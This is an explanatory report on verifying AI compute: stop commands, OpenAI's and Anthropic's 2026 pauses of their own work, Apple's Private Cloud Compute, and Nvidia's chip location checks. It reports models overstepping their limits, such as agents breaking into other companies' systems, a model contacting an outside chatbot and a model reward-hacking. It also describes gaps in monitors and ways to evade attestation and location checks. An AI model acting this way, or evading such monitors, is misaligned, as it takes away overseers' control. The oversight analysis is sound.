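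An override lets an owner who objects ignore the command, though it doesn't delay the command itself. The stop then has to wait for an inspector or a court order, which could take days. The software that sends commands also has to leave the override in place. At OpenAI in July, engineers undid a change, and an automated system reversed their decision about an hour and a half later.

The chip could accept a command only if, say, three of five independent bodies had signed it. If each body had a 5% chance of having its key stolen in a given year, and the thefts were unrelated, the chance of at least three being stolen would be about 0.1%, compared with 5% for a single key. The drawback is the time it takes to reach the signers. If each can respond within an hour 80% of the time, at least three will do so 94% of the time, but all five will do so only 33% of the time.

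Additional signatures do less to prevent honest mistakes, because all five signers might approve the same file without noticing a blank field. Human review can still stop some bad changes. Capacity's *AWS outage linked to its own AI tools* (2026) describes a 13-hour outage at Amazon's cloud business in December 2025, after engineers reportedly allowed an AI coding assistant to change a live system. Amazon now requires a colleague's review for access to such systems.

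Routine updates can tolerate all of these delays. An emergency stop can't, but it rarely needs to reach every chip. A dangerous training run or a misbehaving model uses the hardware of one developer or a few providers, which can already end its jobs and cut its power. A mistaken order to one of them would also do far less damage than a mistaken order to every chip. A stop meant for all chips at once, such as one under an international agreement to halt large training runs, is harder to handle. Negotiators could set the agreement's start date weeks ahead to leave time to test the command on a few sites first.

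## Developers pausing their own machines: OpenAI and Anthropic in 2026

OpenAI and Anthropic each stopped part of their own work in 2026 after their models did things that nobody had authorised. Their staff ended jobs and held back new ones, as the operator of any cluster can, without needing a stop command built into the chips. Defining which jobs should stop was harder, and showing anyone else that they had stopped was harder still. Nearly everything known about these pauses comes from the two companies.

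### Which jobs stopped

The earliest pause affected an OpenAI model designed to work on its own for very long periods. OpenAI withdrew the model from limited internal use, added safeguards and then restored limited access, according to its *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026). A larger pause followed in July, after OpenAI agents in a cybersecurity evaluation broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) and *Path to Astra* (2026) describe what stopped and when it restarted. Astra was the company's next flagship model.

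Anthropic described its own pauses in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026). OpenAI paused again in September, and The Tribune quotes the company as saying that it resumed on 1 October (*OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*).

| Pause (2026) | Trigger | What stopped | What continued |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, long-running model; over some weeks before 20 July | The model took unauthorised actions during internal use | Internal use of that model | Safety training and testing of the model |
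| OpenAI, July to 28 August | Agents broke into another company's systems during an evaluation | At first, some tool-using inference in research clusters; for two weeks, reinforcement learning on the latest models intended for deployment; until 28 August, the largest planned run | Work on customer products and other research; smaller training runs |
| OpenAI, 20 September to 1 October | A model in training contacted an outside chatbot without permission | Training, evaluation and tool-using inference of the most capable models | Work outside that definition, such as on less capable models |
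| Anthropic, cyber evaluations; over by 31 August | Claude models gained unauthorised access to real computer systems during tests | Outside partners' cyber evaluations of unreleased models and, briefly, Anthropic's own | Use of released models |
| Anthropic, training; mostly over by 31 August | The same incidents | Reinforcement learning in riskier environments for several weeks | Reinforcement learning in other environments |

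On 1 September, OpenAI was still holding back a few small experimental runs, although the largest run had restarted. At the end of August, Anthropic was holding back some risky environments until they could be manually reviewed, and others until a better monitoring tool was ready.

### Why the companies stopped reinforcement learning

In reinforcement learning, a model attempts a task many times, and the training program adjusts the model's weights to favour the attempts that scored well. For a programming task, each attempt takes place in a sandbox, an isolated computing environment where the model can run code and use other tools. Generating the attempts is inference, and the weights change only in the adjustment that follows. An evaluation also generates and scores attempts but doesn't change the weights.

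A model can do harm outside the sandbox during an attempt, whether or not the result is later used for training, so OpenAI stopped inference first. Immediately after the Hugging Face incident, it paused frontier models in its research clusters wherever a run could execute code or use tools that could reach the internet. It soon restored a more restricted way of running code, then went through the remaining workloads one at a time.

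On 7 August OpenAI added a further restriction. It could no longer rule out that Astra had "critical" cyber capabilities, which in OpenAI's scheme include finding and exploiting unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without human help. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reported that OpenAI was pausing internal activities that fell short of stricter security requirements. Eleven days later, a significant number of workloads were still waiting to move to the new environments, with safety and alignment work going first.

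The two-week pause that made the headlines was only one of several overlapping restrictions. The technology site tbreak told readers in the United Arab Emirates that the pause covered training but not inference. That was true of inference for customers, but OpenAI had also stopped some inference in its own clusters.

### From an alert to a stop

A developer can see much more of its own jobs than a cloud provider can. In the system OpenAI described in August, small detectors inspect the model's internal activity at every token (a short piece of text, generated one at a time). They pass suspicious cases to automated investigators, which use more computing power and examine the model's actions and any available reasoning. For any model at least as capable as its GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI requires this monitoring during all reinforcement learning and evaluations that involve tools.

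OpenAI estimates that monitoring needs roughly 20% as much computing as the inference being monitored. If 10,000 GPUs are generating attempts, monitoring those attempts needs the equivalent of about 2,000 more.

OpenAI aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes of detecting a problem. For the most serious alerts, the safety, security and research teams then have another 30 minutes to establish that it is a false alarm. If they can't, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity. In an early September comparison of the two companies' measures, Fortune (2026) described this pause as automatic, but OpenAI's text leaves it to the staff.

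On 20 September, OpenAI detected a problem quickly but took hours to stop it, according to its account as summarised in Exame's *OpenAI reforça isolamento de IAs após acesso indevido à internet* (2026). The monitoring system flagged the model's behaviour within 15 minutes, well within OpenAI's target, and a person began a review three minutes later. But the run, a single job on OpenAI's own machines, continued for about two and a half hours. An automatic stop that should have ended it didn't work, which confused the staff.

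When Anthropic's new monitoring tool for evaluations detects an attempt to escape the test environment, it blocks the action before it takes effect, ends the task and alerts a person. This avoids a delay in responding, but the tool also ends some legitimate tasks by mistake. Anthropic had to modify it for reinforcement learning, because a model that loses reward whenever the monitor catches it may learn to avoid the monitor.

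For its long-running model, OpenAI uses a monitor that follows a whole session and can pause it. The employee using the model then decides whether to continue. OpenAI tested this system by recreating a small set of sessions in which the model had misbehaved. The monitor caught considerably more of the unwanted actions than before, and OpenAI judged all those it missed to be low severity.

Both companies also restricted network access, which can make a job safer without stopping it. Anthropic's clusters now block outbound traffic by default. Its outside evaluators must, by default, use a sandbox whose only external connection is to the model, and they must verify this before each evaluation. OpenAI now trains its models on stored copies of web pages, according to Exame, and added two independent blocks against the kind of access that occurred in September. Its clusters are not air-gapped,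 however. They keep the connections they need to operate, which presumably include the channels staff use to manage the machines.

### Deciding when to restart

| Pause | Condition for restarting | Who outside could confirm the pause |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, long-running model | New safeguards perform well on recreated sessions | No one with a published role |
| OpenAI, July to August | New safety and security requirements are in place | No one with that task, though outside researchers were on site for some of the time |
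| OpenAI, September | OpenAI is confident that it has additional safeguards | No one with a published role |
| Anthropic, cyber evaluations | New isolation and monitoring are in place; outside partners follow Anthropic's rules | The outside partners, for their own evaluations |
| Anthropic, training | A monitoring tool is in place; some environments also need a manual review | No one with a published role |

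OpenAI's September condition was the vaguest. Condon (2026), in *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites*, quotes the company's promise to resume "only when we are confident that we have additional safeguards" in place. Almost any improvement could satisfy this, and OpenAI decided when it was confident enough. The August condition referred to specific requirements, but OpenAI both wrote them and judged whether it had met them. Both companies had commercial reasons not to wait too long. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) noted that they were preparing for expected stock-market listings.

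Anthropic had used a more exact condition in April, when it froze all changes to its production training environments for about a month because it was creating environments faster than it could check them. It found problems in more than 10% of the environments it was using, such as tasks that a model could pass by cheating. Anthropic had to certify each repaired environment again before a training run could use it. An auditor could check such a condition by asking for the certificate of each environment on the list. The reliability of the certificates would still depend on the people who issue them, and Anthropic admits that its reviewers sometimes dismissed correct warnings as false alarms, which left flawed environments in use for longer.

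Improving the training environments doesn't undo what a model has already learned. A paused run normally restarts from its latest checkpoint, so the model keeps any bad habits it had when the run stopped. In February, Anthropic noticed that a model called Mythos Preview was learning to earn rewards without properly doing its tasks. The company went back to a checkpoint from before this behaviour appeared, discarding three days of training, and changed the environments before continuing. A cloud provider could have stopped that run but could not have known which checkpoint was safe to restart from.

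### What outsiders knew, and when

OpenAI's September pause began on 20 September, counting back 11 days from the restart, and the company announced it on 25 September. *Securing our frontier model training environment*, OpenAI's account of the restart, came out on 23 October, 22 days after training had resumed. During those 22 days, anyone who relied on the company's announcements could easily have believed that the pause was still in force.

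News reports also differed about the cause. Condon linked the decision to a disclosure a few hours earlier that OpenAI's agents had behaved unexpectedly on US government websites. IANS's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models* (2026) linked it to the agent that had reached a public chatbot, and OpenAI's later account supports this explanation.

Anthropic's pauses attracted less attention at first. In mid-August the company said that its most capable models would not require a pause if it followed the safeguards in its latest risk report, according to Axios. Two weeks later it disclosed that it had paused its riskier training environments for several weeks, as Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026) reported. The statements are compatible because a company can stop using some environments while training the model in others. But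 an outsider in mid-August would probably have concluded that only OpenAI had paused anything.

Gina Neff, who directs a technology research centre at the University of Cambridge, called OpenAI's August announcement "the case for safety by press release", according to tbreak. She questioned whether voluntary safeguards work without government oversight. Her criticism is fair on verification, because OpenAI published much about its new rules but nothing that would let a reader check whether a particular run had stopped.

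### Embedded evaluators

An embedded evaluator is a researcher from an outside organisation who works inside a company with access to its internal systems. OpenAI tried this arrangement from 21 July to 11 August with METR and Redwood Research, two nonprofits that study AI safety. The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI’s AI monitoring system in pilot review* reports that each organisation sent one researcher, who could consult internal code, documents and some technical staff. OpenAI employees accompanied both researchers on site, and the computers they used never left the premises.

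The researchers found weaknesses that an outsider could hardly have discovered. One could have let agents hide hundreds of their actions from the monitoring system. CNA's *AI safety group METR finds flaws in OpenAI’s internal monitoring system* reports their estimate that only 75% to 94% of the traffic from OpenAI's more powerful internal agents was eligible for monitoring. An inspector who used that system to confirm a pause could therefore have missed 6% to 25% of that traffic. These findings describe the system as it was on or before 21 July, and OpenAI was already expanding it.

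The pilot probably overlapped with the two-week pause of reinforcement learning, but the researchers were there to assess the monitoring system, not to establish which jobs had stopped. OpenAI later told them it had fixed the flaws affecting its production safeguards. They had not verified this when they published their summary in October.

OpenAI received a 61-page report, while the public received only a broad summary. The company could remove sensitive information from the summary, and the evaluators could not independently disclose what it had removed. AI companies reasonably worry that embedded staff might take secrets to a competitor. But if evaluators can't say that a passage is missing, readers can't tell whether the evaluation found no problems or the company removed them from the summary. METR and Redwood said they expected more transparency in future evaluations.

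In September, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised independent evaluators access similar to that of employees, according to UA.News' *Evaluators find vulnerabilities in OpenAI monitoring system*. The most useful part of that access for confirming a pause would be the scheduler's records for every cluster, including rented ones. The evaluators would also need to be present when the jobs stop and restart, and be free to publish both dates. Anthropic planned an independent review with METR, but of its incidents, not its pauses.

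### Why a class of jobs is harder to check than a machine

An inspector at a data centre can check whether a server is off or read the electricity meter. A pause on "the latest models intended for deployment" is much harder to inspect, because the hardware doesn't show what a model is intended for. If a developer calls a model experimental, the same job on the same GPUs falls outside the pause.

Other definitions have similar gaps. IANS reported that in September OpenAI paused its "most capable" models and their use of tools, "defined broadly". Someone has to decide which models count as most capable, and a model can cross that threshold halfway through its training. A pause on the largest run also leaves room for several smaller ones. There may be good reasons for smaller runs, and OpenAI used them in August to test its safeguards, but a developer could also split its work into smaller runs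 to evade a pause.

Even a sincere pause may need exceptions. Before training resumed in October, OpenAI had teams of AI agents try to break out of its restricted environments, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). The company used its strongest models for these tests, so it was apparently running them with tools even though it had paused exactly that activity. The tests were a sensible way to find weaknesses, but an inspector who discovered such a job during a pause would have to judge its purpose.

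Electricity use would not reliably show whether a developer had paused training, because the developer has little reason to leave the GPUs idle. At an assumed price of $2 per GPU-hour, 100,000 idle GPUs would waste about $67 million in two weeks. The scheduler would normally give them other work, and the data centre might draw almost as much power as before. Measurements that separate training from inference could help, but reinforcement learning, a form of training, includes a lot of inference.

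A fingerprint of the weights would be more specific. An evaluator could record one from the run's latest checkpoint when a pause begins, then compare it with the checkpoint from which the run restarts. If the two match, the developer has resumed from the original stopping point. The developer could still have trained a copy on other machines, so the evaluator would also need a complete list of jobs and would have to check that the descriptions of a random sample were accurate.

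Anthropic wants any coordinated slowdown across the industry to be "legible and verifiable", but it didn't specify in its August post what anyone would measure. Rival developers would probably need a cruder definition of a pause than the ones OpenAI and Anthropic chose for themselves. For example, they could agree to cap the number of accelerators per job or to switch off particular buildings. A limit on job size is easier to check against scheduler records, and an inspector can confirm that a building has no power. Either rule would also stop some harmless work, and switching off a building would halt any safety tests running there.

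## Proving to outsiders what software a fleet runs: Apple's Private Cloud Compute

Outsiders had to take OpenAI's and Anthropic's word for what was running on their clusters, but Apple has built a fleet, Private Cloud Compute (PCC), whose software they can check for themselves. PCC does only inference. It handles requests from Apple Intelligence, the AI features on iPhones, iPads and Macs, when a task is too demanding for the device. Before a device sends a request, it checks that the server is running publicly listed software, and Apple's administrators have no way to log in and read the request.

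Apple's June 2024 announcement, *Private Cloud Compute*, lists the weaknesses of ordinary cloud services that the company wanted to avoid. A provider may promise not to log private data, but an update can accidentally start logging it without anyone outside noticing. An administrator who backs up a server during an outage may also copy users' data. Criminals try to steal administrators' passwords to get the same access.

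Encryption alone doesn't keep requests private, because the model has to work on them. Homomorphic encryption allows computing on data that stays encrypted, but it can't yet handle large language models, according to the security company Trail of Bits in *PCC* (2024). PCC servers therefore decrypt each request, and the user's privacy depends on what the server software does with it.

### One request, from the phone and back

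Suppose someone asks an iPhone to summarise an email. Dittmar, Stephan and colleagues (2026), in *Unlocking Apple's Private Cloud Compute*, reverse-engineered the software on Apple's devices and found that this task uses PCC, whereas proofreading stays on the device. The phone doesn't tell the user which of the two is happening. Their account and Apple's give roughly this sequence:

1. **Permission.** The phone identifies itself to Apple and receives a long-lived credential, which it uses to obtain a batch of single-use tokens. Apple signs both "blind", without seeing their contents, so it can recognise its signature later but can't tell which phone received them.
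2. **Choice of nodes.** A load balancer, which spreads work across the fleet, suggests a small group of nodes that are probably free.
3. **Attestation.** The phone checks each node's certificate and its signed report of the software it is running. It then looks for that software in a public log, and rejects the node if the software isn't there.
4. **Encryption.** The phone encrypts the request so that only the nodes that passed can read it. It sends the request through a relay run by another company, which hides the phone's internet address from Apple.
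5. **Answer.** A gateway checks the single-use token. A node then decrypts the request, checks the long-lived credential, runs the model and returns the summary.
6. **Deletion.** The node deletes the request. Each time it restarts, it also creates a new random key for its data storage, which makes anything left there unreadable.

No party outside the phone is supposed to know both who is asking and what they asked:

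| Party | Knows who is asking | Can read the request |
|---|---|---|
| Apple's identity service | Yes, the account and device | No |
| Relay company | Only the internet address | No |
| Load balancer | No | No, only details such as which model it needs |
| PCC node | Only if the text reveals it | Yes |

This separation also makes it hard to target a particular person. An attacker who had broken into one node would want the load balancer to send that person's requests there, but the load balancer doesn't know whose requests they are. Encrypting for only a few nodes limits the damage further. If a phone encrypts each request for $k$ of the fleet's $N$ nodes, chosen at random, one compromised node can decrypt at most a share

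$$\frac{k}{N}$$

of all requests. With 20 nodes per request and 10,000 in the fleet (assumed figures), that is 0.2%. Over 500 requests, a user would still have a 63% chance of including the compromised node at least once, but the attacker couldn't choose whose requests it received.

### The powers Apple gave up

PCC nodes have no remote shell (the usual tool for typing commands into a distant server), no debugging tools and no general-purpose logging. Only measurements and log entries whose format Apple has defined and reviewed in advance can leave a node. When a node starts, the Secure Enclave (a separate security processor on Apple's chips) loads a signed list of permitted programs, and nobody can add to the list while the node is running. An engineer trying to fix an outage therefore can't install a diagnostic program.

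This must make some faults harder to trace. ByteDance found the cause of stalled training jobs by comparing what the program was doing on every node. PCC's staff could do the same only if someone had approved the necessary measurements beforehand.

Apple can still stop the service. It decides which software to sign and which nodes receive certificates, and the design doesn't prevent it from turning off the power. It can also block a device's credential without reading any of the device's requests.

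Apple also kept some ability to configure running nodes. ConductAtlas (2026), which tracks changes to companies' published documents, recorded a new contents list for Apple's PCC security guide on 7 July 2026. The list, as ConductAtlas reproduces it, includes settings that Apple can change without restarting a node. Two nodes with identical software might therefore behave differently, so an inspector would also need to know the settings. Google's June 2025 outage showed that a small change in data can do a lot of damage even when the code stays the same.

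### An update that everyone can check

Apple has to add the fingerprint of every new PCC release, including emergency repairs, to the public log before nodes can use the release to handle requests. Phones refuse to send anything to a node running a release that isn't in the log. Installing a release presumably requires a restart, since nobody can add programs to a running node.

Apple can add entries to the log but can't remove one without being detected. So if it put a special version on a few nodes to read requests, it couldn't secretly erase the evidence afterwards. But the log also keeps old releases with known flaws, so a scheme like this needs a separate rule for retiring them.

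Apple promises to publish each software image within 90 days of logging it, or when the relevant updates are available if that is sooner. A harmful release could therefore handle requests for up to three months before researchers could inspect it. The permanent record in the log might deter Apple, which has a reputation to lose, but it would do less to deter an attacker who had stolen Apple's signing keys.

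Researchers have had tools for inspecting the releases since October 2024. Apple's *Security research on Private Cloud Compute* describes how they can check the log's consistency, download a release, run it in a virtual machine on a Mac and modify it. Apple offers rewards of up to $50,000 for finding an accidental disclosure of data and up to $1 million for a remote attack that lets the attacker run any code with any permissions.

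Other companies have published less than Apple. *OpenPcc* (2026), which presents a similar open system, notes that Google provides no software image for its Private AI Compute service and that Anthropic has published only a high-level description of its design. For the first release of its service, Google relied on an outside auditor and promised more transparency later.

### What outside researchers found

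Dittmar and colleagues found several weaknesses in how PCC handles credentials. They could use a "single-use" token two to five times. The servers didn't check whether a token came from the credential sent with it, or whether the credential's signature was valid. One device could also obtain six credentials in a row, each good for about 1,000 requests a day. Another flaw could let the node that processes a request link it to others from the same device. Apple thanked the researchers and clarified its documentation but didn't change the checks.

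These flaws did not expose anyone's email. The missing signature check is still worrying because Apple's published source code contains the check, but the live service apparently had it switched off. The researchers found this by sending altered credentials, and could not have learned it from the source code. Outsiders also can't compile the published code and confirm that it produces the same program as Apple's, so they have to analyse the compiled version.

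The researchers found no sign that PCC's answers depended on a user's earlier requests. This is expected if the nodes delete those requests, but a node that secretly stored them and never used them would give the same answers.

Husain and Nguyen (2026), in *The Provenance–Privacy Paradox*, showed how software could pass checks like PCC's and still keep private data. They were concerned about Apple Reference Image, a camera mode announced in September 2026 that sends raw photographs to PCC to certify that they are genuine. They built two small servers of their own, both running software on an approved list. Both processed photographs, but one kept nothing and the other stored part of a gradient, the set of adjustments a training program would make to a neural network's weights.

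For one neuron in the network's first layer, the gradient has a simple relationship to the input image $x$:

$$\nabla_W \ell = (\nabla_b \ell)\,x, \qquad\text{so}\qquad x = \frac{\nabla_W \ell}{\nabla_b \ell}.$$

Here $\ell$ is the network's error, $W$ the neuron's weights and $b$ its bias, a constant that the neuron adds to its input. Dividing the stored adjustment to each weight by the stored adjustment to the bias gives back the corresponding pixel, as long as the adjustment to the bias isn't zero. About 48 kilobytes per photograph were enough to recover a 64-by-64-pixel version almost perfectly. For all 27 photographs, both servers passed every check and returned identical files.

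The experiment did not use Apple's servers, and Husain and Nguyen do not claim that Apple keeps photographs. On PCC, the stored data would also have to leave the node before a restart made it unreadable, and researchers could look for the extra code in the published image. But the phone can't tell the two servers apart, because it checks only that the software is on the list. Someone still has to read that software to find out what it does. Husain and Nguyen recommend that Apple disable permanent storage and outgoing connections for this workload except where an independent audit has approved them.

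Reading the software has become a larger task. By July 2026 the security guide covered a conversational agent with "bounded cross-request state", meaning it keeps some information between requests. A conversation needs this, but in 2024 Apple had promised to retain nothing after returning a response. The guide also covers nodes that check other nodes on the phone's behalf, so the phone no longer has to check every machine that handles a request.

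### Google's data centres and NVIDIA's chips

PCC originally ran only on Apple chips. Apple's *Expanding Private Cloud Compute*, published in June 2026, describes its extension to Google Cloud for the most demanding tasks, with a new generation of models that draw on the technology behind Google's Gemini. The servers combine Intel processors, Google's Titan security chips and NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs. Apple introduced the protections gradually over the summer, so the earliest users did not have all of them.

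Apple alone still approves the software. Google can presumably turn off the machines, but if it installed its own software, Apple's devices would not use it. To keep Google out, Apple uses confidential computing and also holds the host system, down to the firmware, to its rules on public software and administrators' access.

The phone's check is only as reliable as the hardware that signs the report. For components that could leak private data, Apple requires attestation from at least two independent vendors. Compromising Intel, NVIDIA or Google alone would therefore not be enough to break the chain of checks (InfoQ, 2026). This protects against a stolen key better than against a design flaw, because two accurate reports about a GPU's software would not stop the GPU from leaking the contents of its memory.

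Someone might also tamper with a server before it reaches the data centre. For its own servers, Apple photographs the components at high resolution, seals the machine with a tamper switch and inspects it again on arrival, while an outside observer monitors the process. The *2026 Apple PCC SOC 3 Report* (2026) gives independent assurance about how nodes obtain their certificates, but it does not cover physical security at the data centres that Apple rents. On Google Cloud, Apple keeps an append-only ledger of all the hardware in the PCC fleet.

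The log also needs monitoring, because if its operator could show phones one version and researchers another, a secret release might appear only in the version for phones. Researchers can check that the log is consistent over time, but to detect this they would also have to compare their copy with what phones receive.

### Checking a training fleet in the same way

A regulator could adopt several of these methods. A developer could log every version of its training software and, if the software is secret, open the log only to inspectors. Attestation would then show whether a given node had started a logged version, and a hardware ledger would list the machines that inspectors expect to see. However, keeping the software secret would mean that fewer people look for flaws in it.

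However, PCC works because the server needs data from the phone, and the phone sends it only to nodes it has verified. In a training fleet, the developer owns both the machines and the data, so it has no reason to withhold the data from them. An outside party would have to withhold something the job needs until the node passed verification. Even then, the developer could train on machines that weren't in the ledger.

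Training software is also harder to inspect than PCC's releases. Engineers may change a job's code while it runs, as ByteDance's do. A log can easily record every change, but inspectors could not study each one before the job continued. The model's weights also change at every step, so no single fingerprint can identify them throughout a run.

PCC's privacy limits would allow some of what a regulator wants. For example, nodes could report accelerator hours in a fixed format without revealing the model or its training data. The limits conflict more with a regulator's wish to know what a model is being used for. OpenAI's monitoring system reads its agents' actions, and investigators may need to review them after an incident. PCC deliberately deletes the equivalent records, so Apple could not hand them over even if a court ordered it to.

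One compromise would be to run the monitor inside the attested software and let only a defined alert leave the node. Users could inspect the monitor to see what it reports, and a regulator could check that it was running, but attackers could also study it and look for ways around it. An alert wouldn't identify the user, though the node could refuse the request. Each request also includes the device's long-lived credential so that Apple can later use it against abuse. Apple could block that credential to stop the device from sending more requests without revealing who owns it, but investigators could identify the owner only by weakening the anonymity that PCC was built to provide.

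## Checking where exported chips are: Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence and the Chip Security Act

An iPhone can withhold its data from a server that fails a check, but the US government has no similar control over an AI chip that an American company has sold abroad. US rules restrict exports of advanced chips to China, so officials want to know whether a chip sold to a company in Malaysia, for example, is still there. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which enforces export controls, can send inspectors to check serial numbers against its records. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026) describes these visits as effective but too expensive for routine use, given the bureau's small budget.

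An owner can also fool the inspectors. A 2026 indictment of three men affiliated with the server maker Super Micro alleges that they conspired to smuggle chips to China and put non-working replicas, with the manufacturer's labels and serial-number stickers, in place of the missing servers. One of the men allegedly posed as an assistant from a local law firm during the inspection. A replica with the right sticker still lacks the secret key that the chip maker put into the real GPU. Avellar and Grunewald therefore suggest checking serial numbers first, then confirming with attestation from a powered-on chip.

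### From an optional service to a condition of purchase

NVIDIA already had software that could do part of this. In December 2025 it announced an opt-in monitoring service, later named Fleet Intelligence, as a way to save power and find failing parts early. Reuters reported at the time that the software could also estimate where a GPU was from how long its messages took to reach NVIDIA's servers, according to a summary in Tom's Hardware, *Nvidia develops software-based tracking for AI GPUs to quash smuggling concerns*. NVIDIA had demonstrated the location feature only in private.

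The general release followed on 11 May 2026, with installation still optional for customers. The service is free. Early testers included the cloud companies Lambda and IREN.

On 30 November 2026, NVIDIA said it would require neoclouds (cloud companies that mainly rent out AI accelerators) outside the US to use Fleet Intelligence. Three days later, its chief executive, Jensen Huang, testified in the Senate about Chinese access to the company's chips. NVIDIA now describes the service as a way for customers to prove the identity and location of their GPUs when BIS audits them. It also promised to keep visiting customers' sites after delivery (Martin, 2026, *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling*).

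NVIDIA hasn't said when the requirement will start, which chip models it will cover, or whether BIS will receive any data outside an audit, according to Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026). It also hasn't disclosed any enforcement procedure or penalty, according to TechRadar's *Protecting US national security and advancing US technological leadership are core priorities*. NVIDIA could presumably refuse to sell more chips to a company that doesn't comply.

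Fleet Intelligence probably covers only a small share of the NVIDIA GPUs in use. NVIDIA says it covers more than 100,000 data-centre GPUs, but no outsider has checked that figure. Meta used almost that many in a single experiment on fault tolerance. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that the US government had approved nearly 880,000 NVIDIA and AMD chips for Chinese buyers alone by May 2026, although none had shipped by then.

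At least one NVIDIA partner sees an advantage in accepting the software. Richard Rudometkin, a sales executive at International Computer Concepts, which sells servers in Malaysia, told Martin that the new US rules were "another hurdle" for honest customers, but that he would gladly promise to install Fleet Intelligence if that helped his customers get approval for GPUs.

### What the daily check establishes

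The customer installs NVIDIA's read-only agent on each node, and the agent sends its telemetry to a cloud service that NVIDIA runs. The agent's code is open source, so customers can see what it collects.

Once a day, or whenever the customer asks, the service also checks each GPU's integrity by attestation. The NVIDIA Remote Attestation Service verifies the GPU against reference values that NVIDIA creates each time it builds a new version of the GPU's start-up firmware. The pass or fail result appears on the customer's dashboard and in reports that the customer can download and an auditor could ask for.

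According to NVIDIA, this check works only on Blackwell GPUs and the next generation, Vera Rubin. For the older Hopper generation, which includes the H100, the service offers monitoring without attestation, so a dishonest owner could presumably fake all the data the service receives. An owner of the newer chips could still fake a temperature reading but not the chip's signature.

A neocloud that rents out bare-metal servers would have to persuade its tenants to keep the agent running, or run the check itself between rentals.

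A regulator who relied on these reports would also have to trust NVIDIA at every step. The company makes the chip, writes the reference values, runs the attestation service and stores the results, and it earns its money from the customers it is checking. Apple guards against a similar dependence in its private cloud by requiring signed reports from at least two independent vendors.

A GPU would pass this check just as easily in Shenzhen as in Kuala Lumpur, so finding out where it is takes another measurement.

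### Distance from delay

No signal travels faster than light, and in optical fibre light covers about 200 km per millisecond. A trusted computer at a known place, called a landmark server, sends the chip an unpredictable number. The chip signs the number and sends it back, and the landmark measures how long this took. If $v$ is the speed of the signal and $t$ the time for the round trip, the chip's distance $d$ from the landmark can be at most

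$$d \le \frac{v \times t}{2}.$$

The division by two is there because the message has to travel both ways. With a round trip of 10 milliseconds, the chip is within

$$\frac{200 \times 10}{2} = 1{,}000 \text{ km}.$$

In Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground*, Erich Grunewald explains the method with the example of a chip that is supposed to be in Malaysia. Officials only have to confirm that the chip is close enough to be in Malaysia, not find its address. If the landmark is in Kuala Lumpur, a response within 18 milliseconds rules out both mainland China and its island province of Hainan, because the nearest parts of each are more than 1,800 km away.

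The chip is usually much closer than the formula's upper limit because cables don't run in straight lines, equipment along the way adds delay, and the chip needs time to sign. Every millisecond of signing adds 100 km to the limit unless the landmark can safely subtract it. *Location Verification for AI Chips*, an undated outline informed by interviews with several network researchers, recommends measuring about 20 times and using the fastest result. It also describes a way to get tighter estimates. The landmarks first measure the delays among themselves, where they already know the distances, and use the results to draw a curve of maximum distance for each delay. The curve gives a shorter maximum than the formula does, but the true distance will exceed it in about 5% of measurements.

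If there are several landmarks, the chip must lie where their circles overlap. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) describes one method, which uses optimisation to find the location that best fits all the estimated distances.

### How an owner might cheat

An owner can easily make a chip respond more slowly, for example by sending its traffic through another country, and this makes the circle larger. If an owner in China adds 10 milliseconds, the limit grows by 1,000 km, and the landmark in Kuala Lumpur still can't rule out China. Avellar and Grunewald count added delay as a way to evade the check because it hides the chip's location. But added delay can't prove that the chip is in Malaysia, so it works only if officials accept an inconclusive result. To prevent this evasion, they would need to set a maximum delay and investigate any chip that regularly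 exceeded it.

Making a chip look closer than it is takes more effort.

| Method | What it achieves |
|---|---|
| Private fibre along a straight route | Beats the estimates based on ordinary internet traffic, but not the limit of 200 km per millisecond |
| A radio or satellite link, in which signals travel at nearly 300 km per millisecond | Can beat the fibre limit by up to a factor of 1.5 |
| Copying the chip's key to a computer in the permitted country | Defeats the check completely |
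| Letting a nearby server respond to the timed messages while the distant chip only signs | Defeats the check if the timed response doesn't need a new signature |
| Taking over a landmark server | Produces false distances from that landmark |

The radio link could make a chip 1,500 km away appear to be within 1,000 km, but chips in Hainan or mainland China would still appear to be more than 1,200 km from Kuala Lumpur. A regulator who wanted a limit that no technology could beat would calculate distance at 300 km per millisecond and accept a larger circle of possible locations.

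The key is more important, because the delay only limits how far away the device that responds can be, and that device is sure to be the chip only if the chip alone holds the key. The server case can arise by accident, because a GPU usually can't run the whole exchange without the server's CPU. *Location Verification for AI Chips* therefore says that the CPU should only pass on messages the accelerator has signed, and must not be able to copy the accelerator's key or use it remotely. If the chip has to sign a new number in each timed exchange, a CPU in Malaysia would have to get the signature from the chip in China, which would lengthen the delay.

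A false landmark does limited damage when there are many others. The outline recommends a method that still finds the right region when a fraction of the landmarks are compromised. NVIDIA hasn't published how Fleet Intelligence would measure location during an audit, so outsiders can't tell which of these attacks it would resist.

### How accurate the method is

Most published accuracy figures come from ordinary internet computers. According to *Location Verification for AI Chips*, Kohls and Diaz (2022) located computers in Europe to within about 100 km using 80 landmarks, and Sheng and colleagues (2024) achieved similar precision in the US using 450. Foundation for American Innovation's *The Chip Security Act* gives nearly the same figure, about 60 miles. AI Frontiers' *Can “Location Verification” Stop AI Chip Smuggling?* cites research suggesting that fewer than 500 landmarks would give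 good accuracy worldwide. Voltgrid News reports a more precise estimate, about 20 miles at best, which it attributes to Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology via another news site.

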